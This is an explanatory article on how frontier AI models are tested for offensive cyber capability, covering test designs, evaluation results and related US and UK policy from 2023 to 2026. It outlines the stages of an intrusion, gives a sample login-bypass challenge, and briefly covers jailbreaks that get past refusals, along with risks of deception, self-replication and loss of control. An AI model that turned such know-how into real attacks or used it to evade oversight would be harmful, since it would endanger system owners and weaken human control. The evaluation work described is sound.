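# Cyber Capabilities of Frontier AI Models: Security Testing and Early Policy Attention

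## What offensive cyber capability is and how a model is tested for it

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to enter computer systems without authorisation or to damage them, or to help someone else do so. Testers look for it mainly in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI companies and governments have tested for it since 2023. In 2026 the United States government made it the criterion for choosing which models to review before release.

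Someone who can find a flaw in a program can fix it or use it to break in. Companies pay security specialists to attempt break-ins so that flaws can be fixed before attackers exploit them. A test score therefore measures a model's ability but doesn't show who will use that ability.

### The course of an intrusion

Most intrusions depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. The definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers weak procedures, which would include a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones. An exploit is the working code or series of steps that turns a vulnerability into access or control. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch, a corrected version of the software. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists.

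*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Fudan University, describes a typical attack on a company. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out what the company exposes to the internet. In this example, an automated crawler finds a debugging page on a web server that passes any visitor's commands to the operating system. The attacker gains first access by using the page to run code on the server and install a web shell, a page that takes further commands. The account behind a web server normally has limited rights, so the attacker next gains privileges by becoming "root", the user who can change anything on the machine, and gets past the antivirus software. The attacker then moves laterally, from that machine to others on the internal network: an application server, a database server, and the "jump host" through which administrators reach the rest. The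 attack reaches its objective when the attacker controls the whole cluster. Other attackers want to copy files, lock them for ransom or stop a service. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, divides the same path into 14 tactics.

Attackers have tried to use AI at every stage of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts. In the early stages, users researched published vulnerabilities and the staff of target organisations. In later stages, they wanted more persuasive fraudulent emails, encryption for their malware, or a way to automatically extract data from hacked Gmail accounts. Most of these requests were for advice or a piece of code, and a person did the rest of the work.

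A model can also work as an agent with tools such as a command line. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. An agent might handle a single stage of an attack, such as finding a route from an ordinary account to root, or attempt the whole chain. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, the danger thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves mostly concern a model's use to help a person or to act as an agent. One common threshold is reached when a model enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other when a model can attack from start to finish without human help.

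### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a set of multiple-choice or open-ended questions on security topics. It is easy to repeat and makes models easy to compare, but it measures only knowledge. Once every new model scores near the top, the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

Capture-the-flag tasks, which testers borrowed from human hacking competitions, require the model to exploit a security weakness. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, behind the weakness, and the model solves the task by recovering it. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. They test skills including web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled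 form). These tasks are tidier than real targets because each is designed to have a solution. If that solution is on the internet, the model may have seen it in training.

Some tests use real software and have no planted solution. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for their developers, sets goals on current, off-the-shelf products, and reaching them may require a new zero-day, according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The results still depend on how the test is set up. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and ran its own code there, but the testers had turned off the sandbox that normally contains such code. An attacker targeting an ordinary user would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

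A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence. It tests whether a model can link many steps across many machines, which isolated puzzles cannot show. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that the institute moved to ranges because puzzles lacked realism, had limited complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Early ranges also represented defence incompletely. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, warns that its ranges had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Scores also depend on how much help the instructions give. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested completed 16.1% of their web tasks, and 33.0% with more concrete hints.

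Uplift trials test people working with or without an AI model. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, give both groups the same tasks and compare their results.

### One capture-the-flag run

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes such runs with nine models on 71 tasks. Each run takes place on a virtual Linux computer isolated from other systems. A program called a scaffold sends the model's commands to that computer and returns the output.

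The model first receives a 144-word general message with instructions to work without human input and a list of its five tools: a Python interpreter, a command line, two tools for examining compiled programs, and one for submitting the flag. A second message sets the task. In one sample, it describes a service running on a machine the model cannot log in to and states that the model may read the service's source code. A capable model would look through the code for a mistake in how the service handles input, write a script that exploits the mistake over the network, and search the reply for the flag. If the script fails, the model reads the error and tries something else. Whenever the model stops using its tools, the scaffold automatically sends a message urging it to continue.

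The run ends when the model submits the correct flag, exceeds its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) or reaches the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Scoring is automatic because the submission tool only has to check whether the submitted string matches the flag.

Models do not act identically each time, so AISI gave each model ten attempts at each task, for 6,390 runs in all. Its main statistic, "pass@k", is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in *k* attempts. This can be much higher than the average success rate. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed would have that 65% chance, but one who would be exposed by the first failure would have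 only a 10% chance.

### Elicitation, budgets and safeguards

A model can score low because it is weak or because testers did too little to bring out its full ability. Elicitation is the effort to bring out that ability through tools, prompts and computing budget.

The token budget has come to matter more as models have improved. Older models soon got stuck, and extra tokens mostly led to more failed steps. Working with Irregular, UK AISI found that models from late 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual allowance. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, which is little for an attacker but adds up for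 a tester who must repeat many tasks many times. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with different tools or a larger budget.

Safeguards, such as refusals, filters and access limits meant to stop misuse, further complicate the measurement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, describes stricter refusals and wider monitoring for accounts the company considers higher-risk. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), the newer model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

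Testers often switch safeguards off because an automatic scorer records a refusal as a failure. UK AISI found from its transcripts that one model had refused the task in at least 30% of its runs, so its pass rate could not show what it was able to do. The model often typed its apology into the flag-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A prudent tester also wants to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed, because users find new jailbreaks and further training can undo a model's habit of refusing.

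However, such results do not describe the product the public uses, a caveat that UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes about its own findings. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release.

### Ability, uplift and harm

Except for uplift trials, all these tests measure what a model can do, not how much it adds to what attackers already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. A gang that already writes convincing emails gains little from a model that writes them too. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale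 of attacks. Throughput uplift can help an expert reach many more targets even if the expert learns nothing from the model.

Two studies by the research organisation RAND show how much a model's ability can differ from the uplift measured in people who use it. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people, half of whom had AI tools. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Refusals played some part in this, as half of the participants with AI access met at least one.

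RAND then gave the same challenges to agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved all of them, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge. Both the models and the way of using them had changed since the trial, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. The second study also did not include a new group of novices, so it inferred uplift from the agent's ability rather than measuring it directly. The inference is strong for these challenges, since people had almost never solved the harder ones and the agent needed so little from its user. It does not extend to networks with defenders, who may have AI tools of their own.

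It is harder still to establish how much harm follows. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that risk depends on whether a technique works, how often attackers adopt it and how much damage it does. Its example is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. ChatGPT could write such messages from late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another monitoring group saw a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a provider of free web addresses. The difficulty of writing the emails was probably not what had limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption may just be slow, and their evidence concerns chatbots much weaker than the agents of 2026. Still, the example shows that a new ability need not produce a corresponding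 rise in attacks.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling connects the three questions. The analyst sets out who might attack, what they would attack and by what steps, and then asks which of those steps a model would change. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and who worries that software developers without security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the official cares only about insiders, meaning programmers who work at the targeted plant or utility. They can already write code and know something of the network, so a test of programming or outside reconnaissance would reveal little. They lack the ability to move from their own machines to more important ones while running malicious code, so the test should measure that skill.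 A suitable danger threshold would be that the model's code does this with a high probability of evading standard security products. Gekker, Segal and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while the test is being designed, because a dispute after the result is far more damaging.

Rodriguez and colleagues similarly look for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that demand the most time, money or skill, because an attack becomes much more accessible when a model makes one of these stages much easier. A high score on a stage that was already easy should cause little concern.

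The method depends on its assumptions, so if the official is wrong to ignore outsiders, the test will miss them. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that company frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Many thresholds are also defined by "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, with no agreed measure of either.

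### Who tests, and for what else

Developers test their own models, with the fullest access and a stake in the outcome. AISI tests models for the British government. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for foreign signals intelligence and for protecting sensitive government systems, also tests models for the United States. Independent evaluators include Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which supplied the 50 unpublished challenges in Google DeepMind's study. Their independence is limited because they often rely on developers for access. Irregular, for example, worked with OpenAI on its assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

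Cyber is one of several dangers for which these bodies examine models. The main others are:

- biological and chemical weapons, where the concern is that a model could help someone make or spread a pathogen or poison;
- radiological and nuclear weapons, which together with the previous pair make up the abbreviation CBRN;
- loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot readily stop;
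- automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of more powerful successors.

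## 2023 and 2024: cyber as one of several national security concerns

In 2023 and 2024, governments and AI companies treated offensive cyber capability as one danger among several, and none of their documents made cyber alone the reason to examine a model. The US government did so in 2026 with Executive Order 14409, under which a classified test of cyber capabilities determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

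### The White House commitments and Executive Order 14110

In July 2023, several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to have people inside and outside the company "red-team" new models, which means deliberately attacking or misusing them to find faults. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would pay particular attention to five subjects, in this order:

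- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to design or acquire;
- cyber capabilities, such as helping to find vulnerabilities, exploit them or use them in an operation;
- the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems, including physical ones;
- the capacity of models to copy themselves;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Only the cyber item came with a note about benefits. Cyber capabilities could also help defenders, so a company might reasonably keep them in its product. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They set no thresholds, so a company could find a dangerous ability, report it and still release the model.

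President Joe Biden went further on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such a risk:

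- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Any one of these was enough for a model to meet the definition, even if its developer had added safeguards. The weapons example concerned help for non-experts, while the cyber example concerned automation. A model that coached a beginner through a single break-in would therefore fit the cyber example poorly, but the list was open-ended, so officials could have argued that the model posed a serious risk anyway.

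Biden ordered NIST to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. In the meantime, companies had to report to the government if they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. There was no separate, lower threshold for cyber. The companies had to include their red-teaming results in these reports. Until NIST issued guidance, the results had to cover any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

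In the order, Biden also sought rules that would require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber use. He based this on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, first declared in 2015. He also told the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to run pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

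### The Bletchley Declaration and the first company frameworks

In the same week as Biden's order, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, met at Bletchley Park in England. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), identifies intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of substantial risk from frontier models. The participants were especially concerned about such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also about disinformation.

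Cybersecurity comes first in that sentence, but nothing in the text suggests a ranking. The declaration does not mention chemical or nuclear weapons, and it treats loss of control as a risk that could arise in several domains. The participants agreed to develop ways to test models but set no threshold for any danger.

The companies' own frameworks specified what would happen when a model reached particular levels of ability. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter security and release rules once a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it set formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as a capability that needed further investigation.

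OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published as a trial version in December 2023, gave cybersecurity the same standing as CBRN, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each of the four categories, and it promised not to release a model that still rated high or critical in any of them after safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework followed in 2024. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a later Google model, it covers CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with those of its developers.

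Under any of these frameworks, a company could therefore find a model dangerous in one domain and harmless in the others. The first thresholds to trigger stricter safeguards did so in 2025 and concerned biological weapons.

### The testing orders of October 2024

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (24 October 2024), Biden chose the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of NIST, to lead the government's voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek to test at least two frontier models for their ability to aid offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, and automate the development of other models that could do these things.

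The memorandum treated the dangers less equally when it turned to specialist testing, much of it classified.

| Danger | Agency | Order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | NSA | Develop the capability for rapid, systematic classified tests | 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Seek to develop the capability for rapid, systematic tests, and complete first evaluations within 180 days | 120 days |
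| Chemical and biological weapons | Department of Energy, Department of Homeland Security and US AISI | Coordinate a roadmap for future classified tests | 210 days |

The NSA had to be ready for cyber testing by late February 2025, three months before the other agencies had to deliver a plan for chemical and biological tests. The Department of Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project with facilities for chemical and biological testing. The unclassified text contains no order for classified tests for loss of control.

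Nuclear testing had the same first deadline as cyber testing, and the memorandum has separate measures against chemical and biological risks, including screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. The deadlines therefore do not show that Biden's officials considered cyber the greatest danger. One reason for caution with biological and chemical tests was that others might mistake them for weapons development, which the roadmap's instructions required agencies to prevent.

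### The first results from Google DeepMind and AISI

While officials were writing these documents, researchers were starting to measure what models could do. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google DeepMind's first Gemini models, summarises the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. To test cyber capabilities, the testers gave the models a command line and a range of capture-the-flag tasks. The most capable versions solved various entry-level challenges, but every model struggled with tasks that required longer exploration and planning. The testers also checked whether models could recognise security fixes and find vulnerabilities in source code.

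DeepMind's tests for other dangers also found limited ability. Agents built on the models were not close to succeeding at most of the difficult tasks involved in acquiring resources or improving themselves. Another test gave models an incentive to modify the computer systems they ran on, but they generally failed to notice the opportunity without hints. DeepMind also studied persuasion and deception in one-to-one conversations with people.

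UK AISI published its first results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, in May 2024. The paper covers five publicly available models, identified only by colour. For cyber, the institute used 83 public challenges written for high-school students, 12 public challenges for university students, and 10 private challenges that could not have been in the models' training data. A model had three attempts at each challenge.

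The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university set, they sometimes reverse engineered files but made no progress on any other type of problem. They performed similarly on the private challenges, so they probably had not just memorised published answers.

The chemistry and biology results looked more worrying. AISI asked the models more than 600 private, expert-written questions. Several models answered about as well as people with doctoral training who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. However, the questions tested only knowledge, so the results do not show that models were closer to helping someone make a weapon than to helping someone break into a network. AISI said it was developing tests of longer scientific planning and execution.

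AISI tested models as agents on software tasks. The two strongest completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, but none of the long ones, some of which would take up to 20 hours. In a test of safeguards, simple jailbreaks got all four models to answer almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. AISI stressed that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

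### Cybench and human solving time

AISI's challenges had only a rough measure of difficulty, the age group they were written for. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), a public test suite from Stanford University, used a measure based on human performance. Its 40 tasks come from four professional-level hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, digital forensics, the exploitation of compiled programs, and miscellaneous skills.

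For each task, the researchers recorded the first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team in the competition took to find the flag. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The measure is objective but imperfect, because team sizes varied between competitions and one competition counted only its eight best teams.

In one task with a 52-minute solve time, the agent receives the source code of a login service and must get in. One file shows that the username and password are both "admin". The service also requires a one-time password, but a flaw in how the code compares values lets an attacker bypass it. The agent has to notice both mistakes, write a request that exploits them, and send it to the live server to obtain the flag.

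Zhang and colleagues also broke tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contained the credentials, to give partial credit and to see whether guidance helped.

The 2024 paper Cybench tested eight models on 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions, giving each model one attempt per task and at most 15 rounds of commands. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% and its o1-preview 10%. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. When given smaller questions as a guide, GPT-4o solved a login task that had taken the fastest team 52 minutes.

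On the hardest task, none of the models could execute the attack even when told which technique to use. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current agents posed limited risk because they could not complete difficult tasks, but warned that agents might soon far outperform existing hacking tools. They released the suite anyway, arguing that similar tools were already public and that policymakers needed evidence.

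### The joint American and British tests

On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it early access to major new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). Before then, governments had no standing arrangement with the largest American developers for testing models before their US release. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, according to NIST's official announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The parties also agreed to collaborate on ways to reduce risks.

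The US and UK AI Safety Institutes first tested a model jointly when they evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and both shared initial findings with Anthropic before release.

The British institute used 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them private. Expert reviewers rated the skill each one required. The lowest level was "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little or no security knowledge. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, a "practitioner" three to ten, and an "expert" more than ten. No challenge reached the two highest levels, which correspond to nation states.

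The new Sonnet solved 90% of the non-expert tasks in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 82% for the version released in June. At apprentice level, it solved 36%, compared with 29%. All the models failed three tasks rated at practitioner level or above.

The testers then helped the new Sonnet with some of the tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one apprentice-level web task, they gave it the correct strategy and a skeleton of the code, but it still failed to write a working exploit. In a harder task, it consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with hints.

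The American institute ran Cybench with ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt. The new Sonnet solved 32.5% of tasks at least once and o1-preview solved 35%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The institutes repeated the exercise in December for a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved 45% of Cybench tasks, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Because there were only 40 tasks, each figure had a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The task-by-task results are firmer evidence of progress, because o1 solved every task that any of the other models had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had solved.

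On the British challenges, o1 scored 79% at non-expert level, against 90% for the new Sonnet. The report's summary puts o1's apprentice-level score at 46%, the same as Sonnet's, but the detailed results put it at 36%.

The institutes did not judge in either report whether the model was safe to release, and they described their findings as preliminary and partial. The British institute added that it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities.

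### Why the results reassured readers, and why they should not have

Most readers at the time found the cyber results reassuring because the best models did well on beginners' problems but failed most of those that would challenge a junior professional. The institutes also compared each new model with others already on the market. A new model that performed like its rivals seemed to give attackers little they could not already get.

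Test results for other dangers could seem more alarming than those for cyber. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, responded to the Sonnet test with *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, which focused on biology and safeguards. The new Sonnet had outperformed human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when given software tools.

The cyber scores were a poor basis for reassurance because they depended heavily on elicitation. Cybench allows a direct comparison because Stanford and US AISI both ran it on some of the same models. At Stanford, Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds, and their agent could remember only the last three. US AISI allowed 100 messages and provided more tools. In US AISI's December results, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 26.2% of single attempts, compared with 17.5% at Stanford, and o1-preview succeeded in 25.8%, compared with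 10%. With ten attempts per task, Sonnet solved 32.5% of tasks at least once and o1-preview solved 35%.

In US AISI's test of the new Sonnet, models also exceeded the apparent 11-minute ceiling. All four models, including three that Zhang and colleagues had also tested, solved a 75-minute task at least once in ten attempts. Three of the four solved the 52-minute login task without guidance. US AISI had fixed errors in some of the challenges, which may account for part of the improvement, but the models did much better without a new generation of training.

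US AISI and the British institute both spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, and they acknowledged that their results might therefore understate what the models could do. They also used one basic agent design. The British institute's first Python tool had faults, and performance improved once staff fixed them. The pre-release version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and the testers only partly solved these problems.

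The effect of raising the message limit was also hard to predict. For the new Sonnet, cutting the limit from 100 to 50 lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, so US AISI suggested that a limit above 100 would probably add little. A month later, o1 continued to solve tasks at message counts where the other models had largely stopped improving.

Evaluators also had limited time and access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the June version, inferred from what Anthropic had not said that AISI had received only "maximally shallow access" to the model. Its author had no direct knowledge of the arrangement. The post argued that users, with more time and with techniques discovered later, might bring out dangerous capabilities that such a test had missed. The institutes similarly expected users to find ways of improving the models' performance that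 their own short joint tests had not revealed.

The choice of tasks left other gaps. Most of the British challenges were at the two lowest skill levels, so they were useful for detecting a model that had reached apprentice level but not for measuring one far beyond it. The institute had not tested social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or knowledge of critical infrastructure, and only two of its tasks involved malicious code. US AISI wanted future tests to cover lateral movement and evasion of defences.

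Comparing each new model with existing ones was also a weak safeguard over time. In the December results, GPT-4o solved 27.5% of Cybench tasks, the June Sonnet 32.5%, the new Sonnet and o1-preview 35%, and o1 45%. Each model could look like a small improvement on the one before, even though the total gain across models released within about six months was large.

Later models have surpassed all these scores. According to UK AISI, by 2025 models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and one had completed tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience.

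## Why cyber tests advanced faster than tests for biological and loss-of-control risks

Testers can check whether a model can break into a server by letting it try on a test machine. To check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they need a stand-in, such as exam questions, a written plan or laboratory work with a harmless virus. Loss of control is even harder to test because it depends on what a model would do when free to choose its own actions.

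| | Offensive cyber | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can observe | The break-in itself, on a test system | Answers, written plans, or laboratory work with a stand-in | Behaviour in situations the testers have arranged |
| What settles the result | Usually an automatic check | Answer keys, experts or laboratory instruments | Often a judgement about why the model acted as it did |
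| What the result leaves open | Whether the attack would succeed against active defenders | Whether a person could carry out the work with a dangerous pathogen | Whether the model would act the same way outside a test |

### What makes cyber easy to test

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and uses a command line, OpenAI tested it 16 times on each of more than 100 hacking-contest challenges. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company also built a replica of a small online retailer's network and had the model attack it 30 times in each of three conditions: with only a goal and a login key, with a rough plan as well, and with part of the solution code.

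Software checks the flags, so nobody has to read 1,600 transcripts. Partial progress is harder to score. In the retailer's network, OpenAI could automatically detect when a model had found a randomly generated password, but had more trouble establishing that a model had gained the ability to run code on another machine. The company therefore left some necessary steps out of its analysis and called the result a rough measure.

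A cyber test also takes place in the same medium as a real attack. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can find a flaw, write the exploit and operate directly within digital systems, whereas a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory work. An exploit that works on a copy of a product should work on the same version elsewhere, if the settings match. Test scores still predict harm poorly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics who noted that the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led to no catastrophe, even though the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

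Hacking contests gave testers ready-made problems, and new contests keep adding more. In 2025 OpenAI added more recent contests to its test set and removed trivial tasks, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new version. There are no similar contests for making pathogens, so testers have had to pay specialists to write questions. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by the frontier-model evaluator METR, puts the cost of one leading question set, the Virology Capabilities Test, at an estimated $0.4 million and the cost of another, LAB-Bench, at $2.9 million. Once the questions exist, however, a tester can run them on a new model about as easily as a set of hacking challenges.

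Existing government expertise doesn't clearly set cyber apart. Governments employed people who knew how to break into computers, which may have helped them start testing quickly, but the evidence for this is thin. Biden's testing orders of October 2024 set the first deadline for cyber well before the one for biology, but nuclear tests had the same deadline as cyber. Governments also employ biologists. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first hands-on biology trials, in which staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory took part.

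### The contribution of general coding progress

A model that gets better at reading and debugging code also gets better at finding mistakes an attacker could use. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a strong correlation between models' general reasoning ability and their success on Cybench, the Stanford suite of contest tasks. Developers working to improve general reasoning could therefore raise cyber scores without intending to.

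By 2026, general coding skill no longer fully explained models' cyber capabilities. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) offers an outsider's guess that Mythos was the first model whose developer seriously trained it on cyber tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success. A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, provides somewhat better evidence that cyber-specific training matters. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, coding was among the model's largest gains over its predecessor, but it remained weaker than the Mythos models at cyber offence, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training.

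Better coding ability also makes AI more useful in biology. Scientists design proteins and other biological molecules with specialised AI tools that used to require some programming skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can now carry out some of these design workflows themselves, which lets less experienced people use the tools and lets experts try far more designs. These gains take longer to measure than gains in hacking, because a laboratory has to test whether a new protein design works, while a new coding model can attempt a hacking challenge on the day its training ends.

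### How a biological uplift trial works

In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site ran what was then the largest trial of AI assistance in a physical biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial, which tested whether AI would help novices with "reverse genetics", making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers could not ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they substituted an adeno-associated virus, a type common in gene therapy, that carried the gene for a fluorescent protein.

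After obtaining ethical approval and registering their plan, the organisers recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The organisers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network.

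The participants then spent 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The organisers stated each goal but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the two groups' samples so that the assessors could not tell who had used AI.

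Much of the trial's grading was mechanical, with instruments counting living cells and measuring DNA, and a sequencing company reading the assembled DNA. Biology tests can therefore have clear, machine-checked outcomes too. But the trial measured what a person can do with a model's help, so it needed many participants, and the cells they worked with took weeks to grow.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was well within what chance would produce. On cell culture alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data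 were thus compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

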